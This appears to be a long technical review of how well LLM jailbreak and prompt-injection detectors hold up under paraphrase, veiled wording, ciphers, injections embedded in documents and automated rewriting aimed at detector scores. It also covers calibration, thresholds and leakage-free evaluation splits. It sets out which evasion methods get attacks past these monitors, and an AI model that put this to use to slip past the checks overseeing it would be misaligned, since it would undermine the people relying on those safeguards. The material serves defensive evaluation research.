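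Using the mean of the scores as the training target worked badly. It often gave the lowest flip rates, because training pushed the scores upward and the detectors called almost everything safe. For some detectors, no response remained in the confidently unsafe bin. Accuracy on separate, human-labelled data fell. A low flip rate therefore shows little by itself, since a detector that gives every item the same verdict has a flip rate of zero.

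Pinneri and Louizos instead chose a target that depends on the shape of the scores. They convert each score p to log-odds, z = log(p / (1 − p)), and measure skew from the quartiles Q1, Q2 and Q3 of the z values:

skew = (Q1 + Q3 − 2 × Q2) / (Q3 − Q1)

A clearly positive skew means that a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, so the target is the 25th percentile of the scores. If a few look much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile. For roughly symmetric scores it is the 40th, which is slightly cautious. For example, if five versions score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95, the skew is about 0.66 and the target is 0.25, compared with a mean of 0.46.

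Training then reduces the average distance between the n scores and the target p̂:

L = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

Training required little compute and no human labels. The team trained small add-on matrices (a method known as LoRA) instead of the whole model, made four passes over the data, and needed one graphics processor with at least 32 GB of memory.

The flip rate, averaged over the three bins and six detectors, fell from 36.1% to 14.9%. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels, rose for five of the six detectors. The average gain was 1.6 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of about 2.5%. Both ShieldGemma models still classified fewer than half of the responses correctly.

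The average over bins makes the improvement look larger than it was, because it gives the tiny unsafe bins as much weight as the huge safe ones. The split at 0.5 gives a less favourable picture:

| Detector | Flip rate among responses scored unsafe, before / after training | Flip rate among responses scored safe, before / after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% / 50.0% | 0.54% / 1.59% |
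| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% / 36.8% | 1.29% / 2.90% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 79.7% / 65.4% | 1.48% / 2.33% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67.4% / 46.8% | 4.28% / 3.63% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% / 35.7% | 1.09% / 1.78% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% / 33.8% | 0.84% / 3.56% |

For five of the six detectors, flips became more common after training among responses scored as safe, which are the great majority. The total number of flips probably rose for Llama Guard 3 8B. Based on the counts inferred above, at most about 1.4% of all its responses flipped before training and at least 1.6% flipped afterwards, since the rates in both groups were at least that high.

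Flip rates by bin can also change when no verdict changes. Pinneri and Louizos tried temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant. This moves all scores toward or away from 0.5 but never across it. ShieldGemma 9B's flip rate still fell from 38.9% to zero in the confidently unsafe bin and from 50.0% to 3.2% in the ambiguous bin, only because responses moved between bins. Splitting the flip rate at the threshold the detector will use avoids this problem.

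Pinneri and Louizos tested four styles absent from training, including legalese and pirate talk, to check whether the detectors had only learned the paraphraser's style. Flips fell for all six detectors in the confidently unsafe bin but rose for three in the confidently safe bin. One of the three was Llama Guard 3 8B, whose rate rose from 6.5% to 10.0%. The researchers acknowledge that their training and test paraphrases may share stylistic artefacts, and recommend human-written variants for future tests.

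The remedy also cannot identify when a detector is wrong about a whole set. If a detector scores nine versions of an attack as safe and the tenth as unsafe, the skew rule sets the target among the nine, and training removes the one correct verdict. Preventing that would require labelled attacks.

### A guarantee for harmless prompts

*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, 2026) avoids the labelling problem by starting from harmless prompts, so that every block is an error. The study ran paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts through Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. At their default thresholds, the five detectors blocked between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. The prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so false alarms should be less frequent in ordinary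 use.

Punjabi's remedy, paraphrase-conformal calibration, leaves the detector alone and sets a separate threshold for each prompt. It relies on an assumption called exchangeability. For a harmless prompt and its paraphrases, the detector's scores should be equally likely to fall in any order, so nothing marks out the original. The usual calculation for such a test, with m paraphrases and a score where higher means riskier, is:

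p-value = (1 + number of paraphrases scoring at least as high as the prompt) / (m + 1)

A harmless prompt compared with 19 of its paraphrases has at most a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of them. A system that blocks a prompt only when this happens has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, no matter how poor the detector is or how few prompts have been tested.

That generality also means the guarantee doesn't limit how many attacks get through. Its proof uses only the scores of harmless prompts. A detector that returned random numbers would satisfy it, blocking 5% of harmless prompts and 5% of attacks.

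In Punjabi's tests, calibration lowered false alarms to 11–23%, but the share of attacks caught on JailbreakBench, a public set of attacks, fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five detectors then caught only 10–14% of attacks, about as often as the calibrated detectors blocked harmless prompts.

Setting the threshold from a prompt's own paraphrases may explain much of this. Paraphrases of an attack are usually attacks too, so if the detector scores them all highly, the original doesn't stand out and the system allows it. Llama Guard 4 kept the highest detection rate, 42%, and Punjabi proposes using differences in this rate to tell which detectors have learned to ignore paraphrasing. But if the threshold works as described above, a detector that ignores paraphrasing completely would do worst, so a high rate after calibration isn't clearly a good sign.

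The exchangeability assumption may not hold either. If the scores were exchangeable, the p-values of harmless prompts would be spread evenly, but for all five detectors they were not. The largest gap between the observed and even distributions ranged from 0.13 to 0.28. Tied scores could cause part of this gap. A model's paraphrases may also differ systematically from the original prompts, in which case the original stands out and the guarantee fails.

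### Spelling errors and veiled requests

In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 13 guardrail models and two configurations of Mistral, a general-purpose model, on 100 clearly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. Because the prompts are labelled, a changed verdict can be counted as a new error or a correction. Some of the changes to the prompts damage the text, through spelling errors, disguised keywords or ciphers. The closest to a paraphrase is a veiled version, which makes the same request indirectly, for example through euphemism. They wrote the veiled versions by hand because they found that automatic methods often changed the meaning.

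All 15 models missed more of the veiled prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B, by far the most downloaded guardrail model at the time, went from missing 1 prompt in 100 to missing 32. Llama Guard 2 went from 8 to 50 and ShieldGemma 9B from 28 to 49. The four Granite Guardian models did best, with 3 to 9 misses.

Granite Guardian 3 2B missed no unsafe prompt with any single type of spelling error, but it blocked 40 to 62 of the 100 safe prompts once they contained errors, compared with 3 before. It seems to have reacted to the misspellings themselves, which casts doubt on its apparent strength. In a more extreme case, Llama Guard 3 1B blocked 70% of the unsafe prompts and 94% of the safe ones when they were encoded with one of the ciphers.

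This part of the study included no veiled versions of the safe prompts, the same gap as in the stress test that rewrote only attacks on agents. Granite Guardian may have missed so few veiled prompts because it blocks indirect language in general.

Bassani and Sanchez also found that no single type of spelling error got more than 13 of the 100 unsafe prompts past Llama Guard 3 8B, but an attacker who could choose the most effective of five types for each prompt would get 20 past it (the at-least-one count). They warn against reading good results as proof of robustness, because the prompts are few and blatantly unsafe, and more deceptive requests would probably lead to more misses.

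### An unchanged query among retrieved documents

She and colleagues left the query unchanged, so they did not need to check whether a rewording had kept its meaning. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the user's query before a language model answers. For each of 6,795 harmful queries, they retrieved five passages from Wikipedia and compared how a detector classified the query with and without them. The passages are harmless and the request is still there, so the classification should not change.

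The flip rate averaged 10.9% and ranged from 3% to 24% across five detectors (three versions of Llama Guard and two GPT-oss models prompted to act as detectors). Because every query was harmful, each flip was either a new miss or a correction, and on average 72% were new misses. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, flipping on 24% of queries. About nine in ten of those flips were new misses, so its miss rate rose by roughly 19 percentage points.

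A single retrieved passage produced most of the effect, and adding more made little difference. As a control, she and colleagues also replaced the relevant passages with random ones. Flip rates fell for Llama Guard 3 and both GPT-oss models but rose for Llama Guard 4, so unrelated text was enough to change that detector's judgments.

When the detectors judged a model's response instead of the query, the flip rate averaged 8.4% and the ranking changed. GPT-oss-20B, the second most stable detector on queries, was the least stable on responses, while Llama Guard 4 became the most stable of the Llama Guards. The responses had no labels, so the team classified 150 flips by hand and found that 64% were for the worse. Explaining the added context in the detector's prompt helped only slightly, as did more reasoning effort.

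A simple way to avoid the problem for queries is to screen them before adding the documents. The documents would still need their own check, since they can carry attacks.

### Rewording that weakens the attack

If a detector's label on a harmful query flips to "safe", the detector has failed, but the attack may still not work. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) followed reworded attacks through to the target model. Their detector checks incoming prompts in two stages, comparing each prompt first with about 2,400 stored jailbreak prompts and then with summaries of known attack strategies.

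The team started with 1,440 jailbreak prompts aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, an older model with weak safeguards. Another model replaced words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds and stopped once a prompt no longer resembled the stored ones closely enough for the first stage to catch it. The results, with the original prompts for comparison, were:

| | Passed the first stage | Passed both input stages | Succeeded against the target |
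|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompts | 16.1% (232) | 3.3% (48) | 1.4% (20) |
| Original prompts | not given | 6.9% | 4.9% |

A test of the first stage alone would have counted 232 successful evasions, more than eleven times the number of attacks that worked. Rewording also reduced the overall success rate. About 71% of the original prompts that passed the detector succeeded, but only 42% of the reworded ones did. Chang and colleagues suggest that making a prompt less like known jailbreaks may also remove the parts that make it effective. They report no separate check that rewording preserved the meaning, so some of the reworded prompts may no longer have been harmful requests. Running the attack on the target can't distinguish these explanations, but it shows whether a missed prompt was harmless in practice.

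Rewording could succeed more than 1.4% of the time, because the rewriter in this test was aimed only at the first stage and had no feedback from the second stage or the target. An attacker could also keep the original wording where it works, which is 4.9% of the time, and reword only the prompts that fail. Chang and colleagues don't report how many of the 20 successes came from prompts that had failed in their original form, which would measure what rewording adds.

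## Controlled experiments on what a detector responds to

If a detector's label changes when an attack is paraphrased, the detector is reacting to wording. But a paraphrase changes many things at once, so the label change rarely shows which of them mattered. A controlled experiment changes one feature at a time. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports one on prompt injection, an attack that plants an instruction in text a language model will read. In the indirect form, the instruction sits in a document, email or web page, and the model may follow it instead of the user's request.

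Biswas tested three released detectors without retraining them: ProtectAI-v2 and two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. All three are small text classifiers that return the probability that an input is an attack. Biswas, the paper's only author, labels its explanation of the misses exploratory because the idea came after the main results.

### Harmful wording and a surrounding document

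The experiment varies two factors. Some instructions have harmful wording, while others use harmless wording to override what the model was doing, for instance by making it answer in another language. Each instruction appears once on its own and once inside a document from a fixed set. The mean scores were:

| Detector | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document |
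|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.226 | 0.086 | 0.523 | 0.070 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 86M | 0.105 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 22M | 0.056 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.003 |

The decisive result is in the last column, where a document contains an instruction in harmless words. This is a real injection, so a detector that recognized injections would score it high. All three scored it close to zero. Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content and not to planted instructions.

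That conclusion fits Prompt-Guard-2 86M best. Inside a document, its mean score was 0.072 for harmful wording and 0.005 for harmless wording. When the instructions stood alone, ProtectAI-v2 scored harmless wording more than twice as high as harmful wording. Its weakness was instructions inside a document, where its score for harmless wording fell from 0.523 to 0.070. The 22M model hardly distinguished the two wordings when they stood alone, and its scores also fell inside a document. The three detectors therefore share a blind spot, but probably for different reasons.

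Mean scores also don't show how many attacks got through. Even a score of 0.005 is above the 0.004 threshold that Biswas used for that detector in the rest of the study. And the experiment did not score the document without any instruction. If a document scored 0.001 on its own, a rise to 0.070 would mean that the detector had responded to the added text.

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the documentation page for the larger model, describes the model's target as explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful. The first version had a separate label for embedded text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because the objective was "too broad to be useful". An instruction to answer in another language, with no mention of earlier instructions, may therefore be outside what Prompt-Guard-2 is meant to catch.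 Missing such instructions is still a risk to anyone who relies on it against indirect injection. The documentation doesn't explain why harmful wording raised the score, since harmfulness isn't meant to count.

Such instructions are hard to label from the text alone. An email that asks its reader to translate an attachment may be a colleague's request or an injection, depending on what the user asked the model to do. Biswas removed several categories of ordinary task instructions, such as translating a response, from the benchmark because a detector is arguably right to score them low. But the benchmark kept a category of translation attacks, which both larger detectors missed more often than any other category. ProtectAI-v2 missed 27 of the 30 attacks, and Prompt-Guard-2 86M missed 25.

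Detectors other than these three seem to share the blind spot. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and Xu (2025) tested detectors on attacks against web-browsing agents. Some detectors caught explicit text instructions with moderate to high accuracy but largely failed on attacks without them.

### Length or context

Putting an instruction into a document makes the input longer, and the added length alone could lower a detector's score. Biswas checked this by surrounding the same harmlessly worded instructions with up to 600 characters of either coherent text or neutral padding. At 600 characters, ProtectAI-v2's mean score was 0.007 with coherent text and 0.600 with padding, a difference that length can't explain. Prompt-Guard-2's scores stayed near zero with both.

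The two fillers differ in more than coherence, though. Padding is also unusual text, which a detector may treat as suspicious. If the instructions started near the 0.523 they scored alone in the first experiment, padding raised the score a little and the ordinary document lowered it almost to zero. The document would then account for most of the gap, as Biswas argues. Testing an unrelated but coherent document as a third filler would show whether the text has to suit the instruction.

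Biswas always put the instruction at the end of the document and expects its position to matter little. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to test that. The researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and gave it to language models that had received extra training to resist injections. One model, based on Llama 3, refused 6% of the questions in first place and 90% of those in second place. Before the extra training, it had refused 0.5% and 4%. The study tested the language models themselves rather than separate detectors, but detectors trained on attacks that usually come last could also learn to respond to position.

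### Attack words in harmless prompts

If a detector relies on words that are common in attacks, it should also block harmless prompts that contain them. Li and colleagues tested this with 113 harmless prompts, each containing three such words. They then removed the words and ran the prompts again:

| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts blocked | Prompts with attack words blocked | The same prompts without those words |
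|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Only the last two columns give a controlled comparison. Removing the words lowered ProtectAI-v2's false-alarm rate by 30 percentage points and LakeraGuard's by only 11. Most of the gap between LakeraGuard's first two columns must therefore come from other differences between the two sets of prompts, so comparing the sets directly would greatly exaggerate the effect of the words.

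Biswas found a similar reaction by accident. In one experiment, Biswas took about 210 malicious inputs and added a line to each that addressed the screening model. The line was aimed at a fourth detector, a general language model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) prompted to judge whether an input contained an injection. It made this detector miss 31 attacks it had caught before and catch 10 it had missed. On the same inputs, the miss rate of Prompt-Guard-2 86M fell from 55.7% to 4.3%, and that of ProtectAI-v2 fell from 68.1% to 18.6%.

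As Biswas points out, the added line was full of the vocabulary the two classifiers react to, so they had not become better at finding the original attacks. The line was not added to any harmless inputs, so its effect on false alarms is unknown, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that ProtectAI-v2, at least, would have blocked many of those too.

### One threshold on five kinds of data

The main part of the study tests what happens when a team chooses a threshold on one dataset and uses it on others. Biswas set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 399 harmless prompts, so it would block about 1% of them. The thresholds were 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.004 for Prompt-Guard-2 86M and 0.021 for the 22M model. Biswas then applied these thresholds unchanged to every other dataset.

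The threshold data come with 263 direct injections, which are attacks typed as stand-alone prompts. The other attacks are 396 jailbreak prompts and two sets of injections in emails and tables, 60 with harmful content and 150 that override the model's task in harmless words. A fifth dataset has only harmless prompts with attack-related words. The miss rates, with 95% intervals, were:

| Attacks | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 86M | Prompt-Guard-2 22M |
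|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 54.8% (48.3–60.5) | 53.2% (46.8–59.3) | 83.7% (79.1–87.8) |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% (10.4–16.9) | 1.0% (0.3–2.0) | 8.3% (5.8–11.4) |
| In documents, harmful content | 65.0% (53.3–76.7) | 21.7% (11.7–33.3) | 90.0% (81.7–96.7) |
| In documents, harmless wording | 69.3% (62.0–76.7) | 69.3% (62.0–76.7) | 96.7% (93.3–99.3) |

The harmless-worded attacks in documents were the hardest for all three detectors. But each detector already missed more than half of the direct injections, even on the dataset used to set its threshold. ProtectAI-v2 did somewhat worse when attacks were in documents. Prompt-Guard-2 86M caught harmful attacks in documents more often than direct injections, which again suggests that harmful content helps it detect attacks.

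Meta reports much better results on its own private benchmark of jailbreaks, where the 86M model caught 97.5% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In Biswas's test on the direct dataset, the model caught 46.8% at the same false-alarm rate. The catch rate at 1% false alarms depends on which attacks and harmless prompts a tester uses.

The false-alarm rate also rose above 1%. With thresholds frozen, ProtectAI-v2 blocked 39.7% of harmless documents and 46.0% of harmless prompts with attack words, while Prompt-Guard-2 86M blocked 14.5% and 19.2%. Prompt-Guard-2 also blocked 16.6% of the harmless prompts that came with the jailbreaks, so its very low miss rate on those jailbreaks came with many false alarms.

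The intervals are too narrow. Biswas calculated them by resampling the attacks while keeping the threshold fixed, but the threshold is also uncertain. It depends on the four or so highest-scoring of 399 harmless prompts, and another sample could have moved it considerably.

### Bad rankings and misplaced thresholds

A high miss rate can have two causes. The detector may fail to give attacks higher scores than harmless items, in which case no threshold works. Or it may rank them well while the threshold sits in the wrong place. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, with ties counting as half:

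AUROC = P(attack score > harmless score) + ½ × P(attack score = harmless score)

AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores. It doesn't depend on the detector's threshold, so it can stay high even when the deployed detector has a very high miss rate.

For the harmless-worded attacks in documents, Biswas reports both measures. For the three classifiers there is also a miss rate at a new threshold, chosen so that only 1% of the harmless documents would be blocked:

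| Detector | AUROC | Attacks missed, frozen threshold | Harmless documents blocked, frozen threshold | Attacks missed, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.424 | 69.3% | 39.7% | 99.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 86M | 0.625 | 69.3% | 14.5% | 96.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 22M | 0.585 | 96.7% | 2.7% | 100% |
| Language-model judge | 0.909 | 80.5% | 0.1% | not given |

ProtectAI-v2 ranked the attacks below the harmless documents more often than above them. At the frozen threshold it blocked 30.7% of attacks and 39.7% of harmless documents, so blocking at random would have worked better. Choosing a new threshold raised the miss rate for all three classifiers, because they had been catching attacks only by exceeding the 1% limit on false alarms.

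The judge, by contrast, usually ranked an attack above a harmless document, but it missed 80.5% of the attacks because the frozen threshold was too high for these data. It blocked only about one harmless document in a thousand, so there was room to lower the threshold. Biswas attributes the misses purely to the threshold and expects a better-placed one to fix them.

The paper's own results show why that may be too optimistic. Prompt-Guard-2 86M had almost the same AUROC, 0.894, on the harmful attacks in documents, but it still missed 68.3% of them when its threshold was reset to give 1% false alarms. AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, most of which are too high to be usable. A few harmless documents with very high scores can force the threshold up without lowering AUROC much. The paper doesn't report the judge's miss rate at 1% false alarms, which depends on its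 highest-scoring harmless documents.

In a second example, *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built a detector that converts each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and passes the list to a small classifier. They tested it on 60 structured prompts, which place a harmful request inside a harmless-looking template. The detector caught none of them at the default threshold of 0.25 and all 60 at 0.03.

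Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold to 0.03 caused no false alarms, because none of the 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027. Their other results contradict this. At the default threshold, the same classifier caught 95.9% of 2,568 harmful prompts, and 95.2% of the prompts it blocked were harmful. Those figures imply that it blocked about 124 harmless prompts, while the reported accuracy of 95.4% implies about 105. Lowering the threshold can't reduce that number, so the false-alarm rate at 0.03 must be at least about 5% if these figures describe the same test set.

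The reported scores for the structured prompts are inconsistent as well. The paper puts most of them between 0.019 and 0.023, which is below the threshold at which all of them were supposedly detected. The detection rates at other thresholds imply scores between 0.03 and 0.07. In either case, more than a hundred harmless prompts scored higher than every structured attack. The threshold was badly placed for these attacks, but the ranking was also worse than the paper suggests.

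As an alternative, Ahmed and colleagues propose using the lower threshold only when a prompt resembles one of the known templates, for example by mentioning research or education. They have not shown how many genuine questions from researchers and teachers this would block. An attacker could also avoid the known templates.

### Confident misses and calibration

Some systems use the score itself as well as the verdict. They might treat 0.01 as safe and send 0.4 to a person. That works only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that among items scored around 0.1, for example, about one in ten is an attack. Biswas proposes a measure called severity for how confidently a detector lets attacks through. With M as the set of missed attacks and pᵢ as the score of each:

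S = (1/|M|) × Σ (1 − pᵢ), summed over the attacks in M

If every missed attack scores close to zero, S is close to 1. In Biswas's tests, S was between 0.99 and 1 for every detector and dataset with at least ten misses, even though miss rates varied greatly.

Much of this result follows from the thresholds. A missed attack must score below the threshold t, so S can't be lower than 1 − t. For Prompt-Guard-2 86M, that minimum is 0.996. If the scores of its missed attacks were spread evenly between zero and the threshold, S would be 0.998, the value Biswas reports for both sets of documents. S therefore gives almost no information about that detector. It is more informative for ProtectAI-v2, where an even spread would give 0.986 but the measured values range from 0.993 to 0.999. Biswas acknowledges the minimum and lists the threshold next to S in the results.

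The argument about calibration is stronger. The standard check sorts all items into bins by score. In each bin b, it compares the mean score, conf_b, with the actual share of attacks, acc_b, and weights the difference by the number of items in the bin, n_b, out of N in total:

pooled calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Suppose that m attacks get through with scores of at most e. Each contributes at least 1 − e to the average, so their severity S is at least 1 − e. Relabeling them as harmless shows how much they affect the pooled error. If a bin holds m_b of them, its share of attacks changes by m_b / n_b, so its term in the sum changes by at most (n_b / N) × (m_b / n_b) = m_b / N. Over all bins, the change is at most m / N. Adding harmless items increases N and brings this limit closer to zero, but S stays the same because it depends only on missed attacks. A detector can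 therefore have a very low pooled error and still give the attacks it misses scores near zero.

Biswas gives the example of Prompt-Guard-2 86M on the harmful attacks in documents. Its pooled error of 0.062 looks good, but the same error calculated on attacks alone was 0.907. Since the true share of attacks in that group is 1, their average score was only 0.093. The dataset has 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so attacks make up 7.2% of it and contribute about 0.065 (0.907 × 7.2%), close to the whole pooled error. With ten times as many harmless documents, the attacks would contribute only about 0.007.

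The detector missed only 13 of these 60 attacks, so the example is less alarming than it first looks. The other 47 also tended to have low scores, but the detector caught them because its threshold was even lower, at 0.004. This was the detector's best result on documents, although Biswas describes the pooled error as most reassuring where the detector was most dangerous. The two errors do show that the detector's scores can't be read as probabilities.

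Ahmed and colleagues recommend a common safeguard, which is to send inputs that score near the threshold to human review or a slower model. Biswas argues that this rule misses the attacks that matter, because their scores aren't near the threshold. For example, the structured prompts scored at most 0.07, far below a threshold of 0.25.

### Missed attacks on live models

To test whether the missed attacks worked, Biswas also asked two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to summarize all 210 documents with injections. Programs checked for successes that were obvious from the output, such as a summary in the wrong language, and another language model judged the rest. The attacks succeeded 41% of the time on the larger model and 43% on the smaller one.

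Attacks that a detector missed succeeded about as often as those it caught. The rates were 38% (interval 31–46%) for ProtectAI-v2 and 46% (34–58%) for the larger model. Biswas concludes that the detectors don't selectively stop the attacks that work. The intervals are too wide to establish this, because they allow a difference of 10 or 20 points. The 22M detector caught only 11 attacks, so the comparison is nearly useless for that detector.

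The paper also stresses that the detectors had missed most of the successful attacks. The two larger detectors missed 53% to 68% of them, depending on the target model, and the smallest missed 97% or 98%. These shares are close to the miss rates on all 210 attacks (68% and 56% for the larger detectors, 95% for the smallest), as expected if an attack's success is unrelated to whether it is missed. The more useful result is that about two in five of the missed attacks worked on the target models.

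That figure may not carry over to other systems. Both targets were small models with no defence against injections in their instructions, and Biswas ran them at four-bit precision, a form of compression that can change a model's behaviour. The sample had 60 harmful attacks and 150 harmless-worded ones. The successful attacks also had very different outcomes. For example, an instruction to use emoji in a summary worked every time but does little damage.

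A larger study found that some detectors do favour one kind of attack. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested five methods that read a model's internal state instead of its input text. They used 2,000 injections on each of two open models and compared successful and failed attacks with the same 1,000 harmless inputs. The table shows the AUROC of two of the methods:

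| Method | Model | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention Tracker | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.887 | 0.636 |

PIShield learns to separate clean inputs from injected ones, and it detected failed attacks better than successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy for both the detector and the model to recognize, so the model refuses it. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction, which is closer to when an attack takes effect. PIShield's overall AUROC on Gemma was 0.935, but it performed worse on the attacks that did harm.

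The attack set complicates this explanation. To get enough successes, the researchers replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions, which made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma. These replacements all have the same kind of added text, so a method could rank them differently because of that text rather than because they worked. But the pattern was the same on Qwen, where only 53 of the 800 successes were replacements.

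A model can also follow an injection that it is able to detect. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested models both as detectors of injections in web pages and as agents working on those pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it in the separate detection test. Running a model as a detector first could therefore stop many attacks that it would otherwise follow. However, it would also produce many false alarms, because two of the strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5, flagged between 19% and 28% of harmless pages.

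### Rewriting aimed at the detector

In a last experiment, Biswas used an automated rewriter to make 91 of the injections look more ordinary. It could use a detector's scores but had no access to its internals. The original attacks succeeded 35 times out of 91 against the smaller target model. The results for the two detectors were:

| | Prompt-Guard-2 86M | ProtectAI-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed before rewriting | 54 of 91 (59.3%) | 59 of 91 (64.8%) |
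| Attacks missed after rewriting | 90 of 91 (98.9%) | 79 of 91 (86.8%) |
| Rewritten attacks that still worked | 14 (15.4%) | 18 (19.8%) |
| Rewritten attacks missed and still working | 14 (15.4%) | 15 (16.5%) |

Rewriting got nearly every attack past Prompt-Guard-2, but it broke more than half of the attacks that had worked. Biswas presents the last row as working attacks that the rewriter created. Some of them must have passed before rewriting, since the detectors missed most of the originals. If the detectors missed the 35 working originals at the same rate as the rest, about 21 would have passed Prompt-Guard-2 and 23 ProtectAI-v2 without rewriting. Rewriting every attack may therefore have reduced the number that both passed and worked, as it did in the test by Chang and colleagues.

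Nine of the 15 successful attacks on ProtectAI-v2 came from the 13 emoji attacks. Biswas calls this category the most dangerous based on how often its attacks succeed, not how much harm they do.

In the experiment, the rewriter received no feedback on whether its rewritten attacks still succeeded. The success rate of a fixed rewrite is only a lower bound on what an attacker who adapts to the detector can achieve.

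## Keeping all versions of an episode on one side of the split

Biswas tested existing detectors and trained none, so the study had no training data of its own that could contain copies of the test attacks. A team that trains a detector on both original and rewritten attacks could end up with versions of the same attack in both its training and test data. A grouped split prevents this, but the team still has to decide which rows belong together and which data to use for setting the threshold. Published benchmarks differ on both choices.

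### A grouped split step by step

With cross-validation, the procedure is:

1. Give every row a base-group identifier when creating it. If a control belongs with an attack, and the attack belongs with its reworded version, all three get the same identifier.
2. Distribute whole groups over the folds. Each fold should have a similar share of attacks, so a program can place the groups one at a time, always in the fold where the shares stay most even.
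3. Train the detector on all folds except one. Anything else the team estimates from data, such as the weight of a feature, must also come from these folds.
4. Choose the threshold without using the test fold.
5. Score the test fold once. A team that adjusts the detector after seeing the score and then tests again has, in effect, trained on the test fold.

The team then repeats steps 3 to 5 with each of the other folds as the test.

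Step 4 allows a team to choose the threshold on the same rows that trained the detector, but detectors usually separate items they were trained on better than new ones. Suppose every attack in the training folds scores above 0.95 and every harmless item scores below 0.05. Any threshold between those values then classifies the training data perfectly, so the team can't use that data to choose between 0.1 and 0.9, even though the two could perform very differently on new attacks. A team can avoid this by training on three folds, choosing the threshold on a fourth and testing on the fifth, though this leaves less data for training.

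Yan and colleagues chose each threshold on the same rows they used to train the model. This isn't leakage, because they didn't use the test folds to choose the thresholds. If it did any harm, it probably made VISTA-Guard's reported scores lower than they would have been with well-placed thresholds.

### One hundred episodes in five folds

The stress test in which Yan and colleagues rewrote agent attacks makes a convenient example. It has 100 episodes with ten rows each (two profiles times five defences). Suppose a program shuffles the 1,000 rows and deals them into five folds of 200. Each row in the test fold has nine siblings, and each sibling has about a 1 in 5 chance of landing in the same fold. The probability that at least one sibling is in the training data is therefore about:

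1 − (1/5)⁹ ≈ 0.9999995

On average, about seven of a test row's nine siblings are in the training set. The expected number of rows without a sibling in training, out of all 1,000, is 0.0005, so the test would almost never include an unfamiliar episode. With only two rows per episode, the probability that a test row has its sibling in training is still 1 − 1/5, or 80%.

In a grouped split, each fold gets 20 whole episodes, so no test row has another version of its episode in training. With 46 attacks and 54 harmless episodes, four folds can have nine attacks and 11 harmless episodes, and the fifth can have ten of each. Each fold still has 200 rows, but a fold with nine attack episodes has only nine independent chances to miss an attack. One more missed episode raises that fold's miss rate by 11 percentage points, so it makes sense to pool the verdicts from all five folds before calculating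 a rate.

It isn't clear that the stress test used this split. Yan and colleagues state that both versions of an episode always shared a fold. With ten rows per episode, that suggests 100 base groups, but they report 200, which fits groups of five rows, one for each episode under each profile. If a program assigned those 200 groups to folds independently, the other version of a test episode would be in the training folds about 80% of the time, the same as in a random split with two rows per episode.

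Only the trained model could have benefited from a leak, because the five replayed defences did not learn from these rows. Its false-alarm rate would be the most doubtful figure. The model blocked only one of 54 harmless episodes, but these episodes were identical under both profiles, so most of those in the test would have had an exact copy in training. The program may instead have counted 200 groups but kept them together in pairs, in which case nothing leaked. The fold assignments would show which happened.

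### Three kinds of leakage in TRUST-BENCH

For the main benchmark, Yan and colleagues set out to prevent three kinds of leakage:

| Leakage | What could reach the detector | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Rows from the same base group as a test row | Whole groups in one fold |
| Shortcut | Identifiers or formatting that go with the label but not with harm | No task or variant numbers, no written-out tool call, no internal values from the simulation |
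| Threshold | Test scores, through the choice of cut-off | Thresholds from the training folds only |

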